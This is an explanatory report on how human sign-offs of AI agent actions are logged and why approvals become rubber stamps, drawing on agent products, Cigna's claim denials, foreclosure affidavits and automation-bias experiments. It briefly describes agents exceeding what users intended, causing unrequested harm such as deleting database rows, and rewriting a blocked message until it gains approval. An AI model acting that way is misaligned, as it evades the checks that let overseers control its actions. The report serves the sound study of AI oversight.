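# Recording human sign-offs in AI agent workflows

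## What a sign-off record is and what it should answer

A sign-off record is a stored account of a person's decision to approve, edit or reject an action that an AI agent has proposed. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over several steps by using tools such as email, a command line or a payment system. Because agents can send messages, move money and change software, many organizations require a person to approve the consequential steps.

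Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, imagines a firm with an agent that reads one folder of documents, summarizes it and emails documents to people. The firm says that "a person approves every external email". On 6 March 2026 the agent asks to send a message with an attachment to press@example.net, an employee with the account name user:alvarez confirms in the chat window, and the email goes out. Suppose that in September a client complains that the attachment should never have left the firm. What could anyone then establish about the confirmation?

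The agent's log entry records the agent's version, the tool, the recipient, a hash of the attachment (a fingerprint that changes if the file does) and a confirmation under Alvarez's account at 15:40:05. Even with this detail, according to Zhao, the entry shows only that the interface logged a confirmation under that account. It does not show whether Alvarez meant to send this document to this address, understood what was in it, or had the authority to release it.

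### From proposal to log entry

The model inside an agent cannot send an email by itself. It produces a tool call, which is a request for one action with its exact arguments, in this case the recipient, text and attachment. The harness, the software that runs the agent, carries out the call. It usually also writes the log, a running list of events. An approval gate is a point where the workflow pauses until someone approves or rejects the action.

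Developers build the pause in much the same way across products. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide to the company's toolkit for building agents, describes a run that records an interruption instead of executing the tool, then returns the pending request and a saved state. The application approves or rejects the request, and the same run resumes where it stopped. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide from the internet infrastructure company, describes gates that can hold for months. Its sample code sets a limit of seven days, after which the request fails with a note to escalate it to a manager.

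Next, somebody has to program what the approver sees. Cloudflare's sample shows a card with an amount, a description, the requester's name and two buttons. The amount is a placeholder zero, which the developer must connect to the real figure. That is harmless in a tutorial, but it shows that the text on the screen and the arguments the harness will execute can pass through separate code, and so can differ.

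The sign-off is the person's decision to approve, reject or edit what the agent proposed. An edit might remove a paragraph before the email goes out, so the version sent is no longer the one the agent proposed. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) is a design for binding approvals to the actions they cover. When a person edits, it stores fingerprints of the original, the change and the result.

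The harness executes a call after a person approves it, but the call may also have been possible without the approval. Before agents, the approval was often necessary because the person who approved a change to a shared codebase typically held the login that made the change. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that an agent may now hold that login while the person reviews the change elsewhere, and the change can then go through without approval.

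Logging is separate from pausing, and a product can have one without the other. *Right to History* (2026) argues that the pause function in LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents, leaves no verifiable history, and that the field in general has built rules for agents without building the evidence that anyone followed them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does log decisions. Its documentation describes one event for the permission decision and another for the tool's result, joined by a shared identifier. A rejected call produces only the decision event.

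### Four questions about the click

Whoever reviews the email in September needs to know four things. In many logs, they would find little more than a line such as "approved by Alvarez, 15:40".

| Question | What the line supplies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided, and with what authority? | A surname | Whether Alvarez personally clicked, and whether Alvarez had the right to release this document |
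| On exactly which action? | Nothing | The recipient, the text, the attachment, and any earlier attempt by the agent |
| From what information? | Nothing | What the screen displayed, and whether Alvarez could open the attachment from it |
| Under what workload and time limit? | The minute of the decision | When the request appeared, how many others were waiting, and whether a deadline was running |

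The surname in the record may not identify the person who approved the action. In Cloudflare's sample, the Approve button passes the fixed name "admin" to the approval function, so a firm that copied the code unchanged would log the same approver whoever clicked. The surname also doesn't show that Alvarez had the authority to approve. Zhao quotes a draft standard on agent identity from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet protocols. Under that draft, confirmations in an agent's own interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization". Some rule at the firm must give Alvarez the power to send this folder's contents outside, and the record has to identify that rule.

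Bindschaedler and colleagues complain that a log entry that reads "Alice approved" doesn't identify what she approved, the steps that led to it, or the version of the policy in force. Product defaults make such entries common. Claude Code's decision event records the tool's name, the time, whether the decision was to accept or reject, and a label for the decision's source. It includes the tool's arguments only if an administrator turns them on. For tools that an organization has connected itself, even the name defaults to the generic "mcp_tool". Anthropic's *Monitoring* guide for Cowork, the company's agent for office work, describes events that always include the user's email address but omit the tool's arguments by default. A firm relying on those defaults could show that Alvarez's account accepted something at 15:40, but would have to look elsewhere for the recipient.

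The steps before the approval matter too. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), the paper Zhao's email case is derived from, gives a hypothetical in which the agent first tried to send a different email, ran into a policy check, rewrote the message and got a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log showed only the final send, the run would look clean, and an auditor could not tell whether the agent had corrected a mistake or worked around a rule.

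Nian and colleagues also prove a small result about missing fields. If a machine needs a certain field to check a rule, and that field is absent from every log entry that could bear on the rule, the verdict is undecidable rather than "complied" or "violated". They call this "not a deep result", but it means that logging more entries doesn't help if they all omit the field. For example, if a firm's rule requires approval of each recipient and the log omits recipients, adding more such entries won't settle whether the agent complied.

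The record should also show what the approver saw, not just the underlying facts. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compared a review screen that spelled out the consequence of an action with a plain log containing the same evidence. People using the consequence screen approved fewer unsafe actions, understood more and decided faster, although the difference in approval rates is uncertain at the study's sample size. If the layout of identical facts can change the decision, a later reader cannot tell from the facts alone what Alvarez was responding to.

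The approver's workload is the item that designers most easily leave out. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) gives a good list of contents for an action record: the initiating request, the scope of permission, the policy, the tool call, the data touched, the time, any validation and any escalation. The list omits how busy the approver was. Yet *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that overseers who receive requests too often may start approving by rule of thumb, and a bare timestamp looks the same whether Alvarez spent ten minutes on the email or one second. Cloudflare's sample code records when each request arrived but deletes that entry on approval, and the sample audit table keeps only the time of the decision.

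### Five things that products call approval

Products use the word "approved" for at least five different arrangements, and only one of them guarantees that a person considered this particular email on its own.

One kind of sign-off is a person's answer to a prompt about a single action. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the harness pauses for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network.

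A person who approves a plan accepts the agent's outline of what it intends to do before any particular action exists, so the approval covers more than approval of a single action. People seem to treat this as a different sort of decision. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual prompts. According to Anthropic's documentation, a user who accepts a plan in Claude Code can also choose whether to review each later edit or let an automated check take over. A record of the approval therefore needs both the text of the plan and the option the user chose.

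In a batch approval, one decision covers several specific actions that have already been proposed. OpenAI's toolkit, for example, returns all the approvals pending at the end of a turn together, and an application could show them to the user as a bundle. The record of a batch can still be specific. The policy in Zhao's case accepts a single grant (a permission issued by a separate authorization server) for sending several documents to one recipient. The grant lists the recipient and the hash of every attachment, so an auditor can check each email against it.

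A standing permission is a rule set in advance that lets a whole class of actions run without asking again. It often begins as an answer to an ordinary prompt. *Human in the Loop*, from the documentation for another agent toolkit, Strands Agents, describes how a person can type "trust" to approve the current call and have the software remember the decision for the rest of the session. If Alvarez had done that in the morning for a harmless internal note, the email to the press address could have gone out at 15:40 without anyone checking it.

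Logs do not always distinguish these cases. When a user creates a standing permission in an interactive Claude Code session, the log records that click as the user's decision but labels later calls that rely on the permission "config". The same label covers project settings, company policy, the current permission mode and tools that count as inherently safe, and Anthropic states that the event does not show which of them applied.

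Finally, an automated approver is a classifier or model that decides in place of a person. Claude Code's auto mode works this way, and in current versions new interactive sessions in the terminal and in the VS Code editor start in it unless someone has chosen otherwise. The substitution is announced there, but *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), which tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026, reports a less visible version in the Claude chatbot. With a permission set to "Needs approval", the chatbot sometimes let an action through without asking. In one instance it created an email draft, and the researchers had to look in the browser's developer console to find that the request had been marked as requiring no approval. A user who had chosen that setting would reasonably have believed that they were approving each step themselves.

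Bindschaedler and colleagues deal with the ambiguity by giving every decision its own record, whether it comes from a person, an earlier decision being reused or an automated rule. The record of a reused decision must point to the earlier decision. Someone auditing the email could then follow the records back from 15:40 to the morning's click and see that Alvarez had been answering a question about something else.

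### Stopping the action and finding who was responsible

Firms ask for sign-offs so that somebody can stop a bad action before it happens, and so that they know afterwards who was responsible. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a legal study, lists corrective and accountability roles separately among the roles a person might play in an automated process. Nian and colleagues make a similar technical distinction between blocking an action while the agent runs and being able to check its compliance later.

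Suppose Alvarez notices the press address and clicks Reject. The gate keeps the document inside the firm. But if the log records only the tool's name and the word "reject", nobody can show later what the agent tried to send. If the agent tries again the next day with different wording, a colleague might approve it without knowing that Alvarez rejected it.

Suppose that Alvarez approves without reading, and that the firm holds a signed record with the exact recipient and the hash of the attachment. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) calls such a record "evidence of a recorded approval", and the signature guards against someone later denying or altering it. The firm can trace the approval to Alvarez's account with some confidence, but the document has still gone to the press address.

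Tracing the click also doesn't settle who deserves the blame. *Intelligent AI Delegation* uses the term "moral crumple zone" for arrangements that put people without meaningful control into a chain of decisions merely to absorb liability. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that human oversight often fails for reasons outside the overseer's control, and warns against scapegoating the people involved. A record with only a name and a time makes scapegoating more likely, because Alvarez is the only person on file. If the record also showed what was on the screen and in the queue, an investigator might look instead at the manager who assigned two hundred requests that afternoon, or the developer who left the recipient's address off the card.

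## Evidence that approvals turn into rubber stamps

In August 2026 Anthropic published a study in which 910 of 1,053 paid testers approved a plainly dangerous command during a coding task. The study measured rubber-stamping, or approving something without examining it, by inserting a request whose right answer the researchers already knew. Outside software, the evidence comes from records that a health insurer and several mortgage companies kept of how much their staff signed or how fast. Those records later revealed the same habit among people whose signatures had legal force.

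### A dangerous command among routine prompts

A research vendor hired the testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Each worked in an environment built for the study, and partway through the session, one permission prompt was changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

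The testers rejected the command 143 times, which is a detection rate (the share of bad requests that approvers reject) of 13.6%. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated approver, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved and allowed 6 that testers rejected. The other figures are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Tester rejected | Tester approved | Total |
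|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

About one command in ten got past both. On these numbers, if a firm used auto mode and also had a person check everything it let through, the person would catch six more commands, raising the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. They would still face nearly as many prompts as before, because most of what an agent asks to do is harmless. Someone who saw only a few consequential requests might do better, but the study did not test that.

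Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Anthropic's earlier engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for this decline in attention as requests accumulate. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Those who click fastest probably get through the most prompts, so part of the drop may reflect who reached the fiftieth prompt rather than how tired they were. Fatigue also can't explain most of the failures, because about five in six testers who saw the command early still approved it.

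The size of the gap between people and machine is uncertain for several reasons. Anthropic sells the automated approver, and it published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, and developers might look harder at a command that would delete a week of their own work. However, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic also didn't report how often the testers or auto mode rejected harmless commands in the study, and a classifier could reach 100% by blocking everything. That is unlikely here, since an earlier version of auto mode wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff.

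In a blog post the day after the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison accepted that auto mode was better than constant prompts. He also pointed out that it would have let through 11% of dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's related claim that auto mode resists malicious instructions hidden in what the agent reads.

People may also have an advantage in knowing what they meant by their own requests, which the study gave them little chance to use. For its earlier post, Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, all from sessions where an employee denied the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The classifier let 17% of them through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. A request to "clean up the PR"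 (a proposed change to the code), for example, does not cover overwriting the code's history. A tester working through a vendor's exercise has less knowledge of what a request was meant to cover than the person who typed it in real work.

The earlier post conceded that auto mode was arguably a step backward for anyone who carefully approves every action by hand. The August study suggests that few people keep that up for long.

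### How users answer real prompts

Anthropic's usage data are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts (the earlier post gave 93%), but most of those requests may have deserved approval. Their 39% rejection rate for plans is more informative because it shows that they are willing to disagree with an agent. But some of those rejections must come from people who wanted the work done another way, and a prompt to run one command offers less to disagree with.

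Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. As of June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one standing permission for shell commands, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% let the agent run any program in a language such as Python. The second permission is nearly as broad as the first, because a Python program can also delete files or send data.

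Some users skip approvals altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permissions, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. According to Anthropic, the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because fatigue with the prompts was pushing its engineers toward bypassing the checks. Sessions in bypass mode produce no sign-offs, so a firm that studied only its approvals would miss the people using that mode.

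Anthropic also compared harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had opted in to such use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, on the level of deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

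These users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes. Anthropic advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. If users follow that advice, the manual group handles the riskiest work and would show more serious harm even if its members reviewed well. The controlled study is much better evidence that people miss dangerous commands, but the flagged sessions show that serious, unrequested harm does get through manual approval in practice.

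### Cigna's bulk denials

The testers had little at stake, but at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, doctors did the clicking, and letters sent with their signatures left patients with bills.

Doctors at the health insurer Cigna signed claim denials without opening the patients' files, according to a March 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. Cigna's PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) software compared each claim with a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for each diagnosis. Claims that didn't match went in batches to a company doctor, who denied them with an electronic signature. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said.

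The reporters got their figures from internal company documents. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna also sent its medical directors (the doctors it employs to review claims) a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had cleared. One of them, Cheryl Dopke, denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year, or roughly 3,000 per working day.

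A letter bearing Dopke's signature told Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, that a $350 vitamin D test was not medically necessary. The test had confirmed a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, but an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the blood test. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, so most denials would never be reviewed again. The letter's vague wording made van Terheyden suspicious. It did not show whether Dopke had considered his case, but Dopke's 121,000 denials in two months strongly suggest that Dopke had not.

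Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was incorrect to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. Alan Muney, the former executive who led the system's development, said the list picked out claims Cigna had a right to deny, and that making doctors go through each one would add administrative expense. His argument is reasonable if the list is accurate, because a doctor's review would then change few outcomes. But it is an argument for automatic denials, and Cigna's letters presented the decision as a doctor's.

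In practice, Cigna made the important decisions when it edited the list. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage that it had been paying for without review. A company presentation estimated that the change would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, and Cigna added the test. Anyone asking why a patient's nerve test went unpaid would learn more from that presentation than from the signature on the denial. A standing permission for an AI agent works similarly, since one early decision settles thousands of later cases.

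Records of review speed can also do harm, because a manager who looks only at minutes per case will see a careful reviewer as a slow one. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her...* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) reported that Cigna tracks the minutes its doctors spend on each coverage decision. Debby Day, who worked there for nearly 15 years, said her bosses warned her in 2020 to work faster or risk losing her job. She had been catching errors in the files, including one where a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of the newborn who needed an epilepsy evaluation.

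Patients sued Cigna in July 2023, alleging that their insurance policies promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna replied that it had kept the promise because doctors were the ones using PxDx. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that reading in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), holding that the policy's plain language did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

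That ruling let a claim for breach of fiduciary duty go forward, but it did not establish that Cigna's doctors merely pushed a button, because a court at that stage generally assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" and denies that its decisions on these plaintiffs' claims broke federal benefits law.

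A Cigna medical officer declared that every PxDx denial produces its own letter to the patient, and that no such letter existed for three of the six plaintiffs. The plaintiffs alleged that Cigna routinely failed to disclose its use of PxDx, but they offered no evidence. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California accepted Cigna's account and the three lost their challenge to PxDx, so Cigna's own records determined who could challenge the process.

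The case is still open. Another plaintiff left on 12 August under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), so two named plaintiffs remain. According to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed on 24 August, Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The parties proposed a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the plaintiffs to ask to represent a wider class of patients, with written arguments on that request running until March 2027. The trial date is 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

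### The foreclosure affidavits

US mortgage companies had the same problem with paper documents around 2010. In 23 states and jurisdictions, a lender had to go to court to take a borrower's home, and judges routinely decided these cases from the documents alone. They therefore relied heavily on the affidavit, a sworn statement that the borrower was behind on the loan. Signers typically swore that they had personal knowledge of the facts.

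Jeffrey Stephan led the team that signed such documents at GMAC Mortgage. In the *Deposition of Jeffrey Stephan* (2009), he estimated that his team brought him 10,000 documents a month, in bulk. He agreed that he signed them without personal knowledge, trusting that his team had checked them. He said his team did not verify the information either, but relied on the outside lawyers who had prepared the documents. The notary who certified his signature was not present when he signed. Each document thus carried signs of review, including his signature and the notary's certification, although nobody on his team had compared it with the company's own records.

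Six months later, in a Maine case, Stephan put the figure at about 400 documents a day, according to International Business Times' *GMAC showed bad faith in Maine foreclosure*. Over an eight-hour day, that leaves 72 seconds for each document if he did nothing else. He signed the affidavit in the Maine case without reading it. According to Justia's summary of *Federal Nat'l Mortgage Ass'n v. Bradbury*, the trial court found that the affidavit was submitted in bad faith, dismissed the foreclosure complaint and ordered the mortgage company Fannie Mae to pay the homeowner's legal costs. The judge noted that a Florida court had already told GMAC in 2006 to improve its procedures.

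Bank of America employees could not accurately tell federal investigators how many documents they had signed, so the investigators used the bank's shipping logs, which identified the signers. *Bank of America Corporation Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012), by the inspector general's office of the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), counts 809,000 documents over two years, 67,908 of them signed by one manager. The bank supplied incomplete data, so the true totals may be higher. The manager admitted signing without personal knowledge, and she did not routinely look at the case information available in the bank's computer system.

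Bank of America, like Cigna, measured how fast its staff worked. Its management told the investigators that it did not evaluate staff on production targets, but performance reviews listed a standard of 49 affidavits an hour, or one every 73 seconds. The quality-control staff concentrated on whether the name and title stamps were straight and legible.

It is less clear how inaccurate the unread affidavits were. The HUD Office of Inspector General checked seven Bank of America affidavits that stated amounts owed. The unpaid principal matched the bank's insurance claim in every case, and the errors in interest ranged from $16 to $470. American Banker's *Government Reports Detail Pressure on Foreclosure Workers* describes a review of 36 JPMorgan Chase foreclosures. The bank could document the amount owed in only four, and three of those amounts were inaccurate. In February 2012, the Justice Department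 and 49 state attorneys general announced a proposed $25 billion settlement with five mortgage companies over their foreclosure practices.

Wells Fargo was one of the five. Some of its signers admitted to signing up to 600 documents a day. The HUD Office of Inspector General's *Wells Fargo Bank Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012) quotes a 2008 email that told staff to return each morning's documents by noon and encouraged them to set aside 30 minutes a day for signing. Signers often had more than 100 affidavits, so 30 minutes allowed less than 18 seconds for each. They told senior managers that they could not handle the workload.

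To find out how many people the job required, one mid-level manager planned a two-week trial in which she and her staff would read and verify every affidavit before signing it. Within a few days the backlog had grown so large that senior managers noticed and told her to go back to signing without reading.

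## Why people accept a machine's wrong answers

The mortgage signers and the Cigna doctors mostly signed things they had not looked at. People who do look, and have enough time, can also accept a wrong answer because a machine supplied it. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgment. Unlike approval fatigue, it can affect even the first request of the day.

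### Following wrong advice and missing what the machine missed

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person follows a machine's wrong advice without checking it, or despite contradictory information. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the machine did not flag it.

Alvarez could make either error at the approval gate. Suppose the agent's request describes the attachment as "the approved press release" when the file is a client's contract. If Alvarez believes the description and approves the email without opening the file, that is a commission error. Suppose the firm also scans attachments for client names and puts a red warning on the approval card when it finds one. If the scan misses the contract and Alvarez takes the lack of a warning to mean the file is fine, that is an omission error, which Alvarez might not have made without the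 warning system.

In *Automation*, a report on experiments for NASA, Skitka measured both errors in a simple flight simulator. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a moving target centered while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The researchers warned these students that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but said that the gauges and the map were always right.

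The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events, the aid gave a wrong instruction, which the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six.

The students who used the aid guessed that it was right about 82% of the time, when it was actually right about 94% of the time. They followed it even though they thought it made more mistakes than it did, so exaggerated faith in the machine does not explain why they accepted its wrong answers. A line on the approval screen saying that the agent can make mistakes will therefore probably not do much.

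The students with the aid still did better overall, with 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84 for those without it. AI often helps professionals too. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women in which AI support raised the share of breast cancers detected from 73.8% to 80.5%. But an approval gate serves a different purpose, because the agent's good requests would have turned out fine without a person. The approver is useful only when the agent is wrong, which is when automation bias causes harm.

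### Experiments with doctors

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale that radiologists use to report breast images. Each image came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed that a new AI product had produced the suggestions, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten were all correct, to build trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. Sánchez gives the results by experience:

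| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare wrong advice with right advice, so part of the gap is due to correct suggestions helping the radiologists. The system's 30% error rate was also far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. Sánchez concludes that the experiment shows radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice but doesn't estimate how much such advice would affect routine screening. The run of ten correct suggestions does resemble reviewing an agent's requests, since an approver usually sees many harmless requests before a bad one.

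Other studies suggest that wrong advice is worse than none, though the effect is usually smaller. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulation in which incorrect AI recommendations made 223 healthcare professionals less accurate than they were without help. A 2012 review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt pooled earlier studies and found that wrong advice from clinical software made a wrong decision 26% more likely.

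A study that Sánchez describes found evidence of omission errors among doctors too. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the typical reader found 71% alone and 39% with the AI. The study was small and included unusually many AI errors. But it compared the readers with their own unaided work, so the loss of correct advice can't explain the drop.

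Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, used a working AI system that made its own mistakes. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in each of 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with the AI's estimate on the screen. The researchers checked whether each estimate fell above or below 25%, the minimum for one kind of genetic test. They counted a case as automation bias when an expert working alone had been on the correct side of that line, the AI was on the wrong side, and the expert switched to agree with it.

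That happened in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. In another 29, the AI led an expert to correct a mistake. The 7% looks much milder than the mammography result, but it is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right. The rate must have been higher among the cases where the AI could have misled someone. But the experts never repeated the task without the AI, and people find this kind of estimate difficult, so some of the 38 answers might have changed anyway.

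An agent's request usually reaches the approver as fluent text, so experiments with language models are more relevant. Sánchez describes a randomized trial in which 44 physicians worked through six written cases and could consult a language model if they wanted. The researchers planted clinically significant errors in the model's suggestions to one group on three of the cases. That group reasoned less accurately, even though every physician in the trial had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. The course did not fully protect them, though without an untrained group the trial can't show whether it helped.

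*Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports an experiment in which 2,784 participants reviewed AI suggestions in a data-labeling task. People who were skeptical of AI caught more errors than those who favored it. Participants who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error accepted more wrong suggestions than those who didn't. A firm therefore makes it easier to approve bad requests if its approval gate requires a written explanation for a rejection but only one click for an approval.

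### Experience, time pressure and explanations

Choosing expert approvers reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. In the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but they still misread more than half of the images that came with a wrong suggestion.

The pathology study suggests the same. Rosbach and colleagues measured how far each expert moved toward the AI's estimate, on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it). A pathologist who first estimated 20%, saw an AI estimate of 40% and settled on 30% would score 0.5. Experts with more than 15 years of experience scored about 0.18 lower than those with less than five, after the researchers accounted for confidence. However, only two of the 28 experts were in the least experienced group.

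Confidence was a less consistent predictor of how much experts relied on the AI. Those who felt confident when working alone relied on it slightly less, but those who felt confident while using it relied on it more. An approver who feels sure about a request may simply have adopted the agent's answer, so a confidence rating would not show whether they had checked it.

The evidence conflicts on whether time pressure increases automation bias. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) reports that reviews find more automation bias when people must decide quickly. Rosbach and colleagues put a ten-second countdown on half of their images and found 19 cases of automation bias out of 280 both with and without the countdown. They also cite one earlier experiment in which people relied on automation more under time pressure and another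 in which they relied on it less.

The countdown may have made the errors worse. The experts' estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points in the 19 cases under time pressure, compared with 19 points in the cases without time pressure, but the errors varied so widely that this difference could be due to chance. The countdown raised the average reliance score from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant but small increase. In the example above, it would move the pathologist's final answer from 29.6% to 30.8%.

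Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that time pressure in a clinic usually comes from a large caseload, and that a countdown may not have the same effect. Too little time can also do harm without making anyone more trusting. However skeptical the Wells Fargo signers were, they could not have checked their affidavits in the time they had.

Explanations are another popular remedy, and the results are again mixed. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, describe experiments in which people thought longer about a recommendation when shown evidence against it, and another in which such evidence only added to their mental workload. Documents describing a system's training data and known biases reduced automation bias in one study but had no effect in others. Sánchez warns that an explanation produced after the fact may not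 reflect how the system reached its answer. If it is persuasive, it can increase trust in a wrong answer.

Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* plausibly argues that explanations work only when checking them is easier than doing the task unaided and people have a reason to look closely. Suppose the agent tells Alvarez that the client has agreed to release the document. Alvarez would have to search through months of correspondence to check that, but with a link to the client's message in the request, it would take a few seconds. The design of the approval screen therefore matters as well as the explanation.

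Sánchez uses a similar idea to explain why AI helps doctors with some tasks more than others. When AI marks a suspicious spot on an image, a radiologist can check it by looking there, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes almost as much reasoning as making one. In a trial with 50 physicians, those who could use GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult written cases and those who couldn't scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez presents the difficulty of checking as a hypothesis, because the trial didn't measure why access to GPT-4 helped the physicians so little. If the hypothesis is right, approvers who can't easily check an agent's requests will reject some good ones as well as accept bad ones.

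### Whether accountability makes people check

Keeping records might itself reduce automation bias, if people are more careful when they expect to answer for their decisions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in an experiment published in 2000. According to *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006), participants in simulated flights had to justify their strategies and results, and greater accountability led to fewer omission and commission errors and better overall performance.

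Participants also made fewer errors when researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Cigna and Bank of America instead held employees accountable for speed, which gave employees a reason to check less.

Professional pilots responded differently. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, tested pilots of computerized aircraft in simulated flights and found that imposing accountability on them made no significant difference. The pilots who reported feeling accountable for their own performance did double-check the automation more. But careful people may be more likely to feel accountable, so this doesn't show that an employer can create the feeling. Most of the pilots may also have felt responsible for their flying already, so the experimenters could add little.

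*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a test in which 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task. Their computer aid was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, but this difference disappeared when the researchers held students accountable. Even the better aid was wrong one time in five, so the students had plenty of errors to find. An approver whose agent is almost always right could check carefully for weeks without finding an error, and it is less clear that accountability would keep them checking.

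None of these experiments tested the effect of telling people that their decisions are logged. The participants in the 2000 experiment had to explain themselves, and a log that nobody reads doesn't lead people to expect that. In Anthropic's coding study, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, and most still approved the dangerous command. A firm should therefore not expect much from putting "your decision will be recorded" on the approval screen.

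The firm could come closer to the conditions of the successful experiment by having a colleague pick a few approvals each month and ask the approvers how they checked each request. Approvers have to know about this in advance for it to work. The colleague should also ask about rejected requests, because otherwise an approver could avoid awkward questions by rejecting anything unfamiliar.

Adding a second approver may help less than it seems. Cummings points to research on "social loafing", people's tendency to feel less responsible for a task when they share it with a group. She suggests the computer may act as another member of the group, so people leave part of the responsibility to it. A firm that wants two approvers could give each a different thing to check, such as the recipient or the attachment.

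### Whether long use of agents erodes the skill to oversee them

Even a motivated approver has to know enough about the work to recognize a mistake. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that using agents erodes this ability, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer".

One argument is that people keep a skill by using it, so when an agent takes over the work, its overseer gets less practice and loses track of the details. The agent also produces plans, tool calls and files faster than anyone can read them, so the overseer begins to rely on shortcuts. Both changes leave the overseer poorly prepared to notice a rare, serious error. For example, if Alvarez used to choose the attachments personally, Alvarez would have known which files were confidential. After a year of letting the agent choose, Alvarez might not notice that it had attached a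 confidential file.

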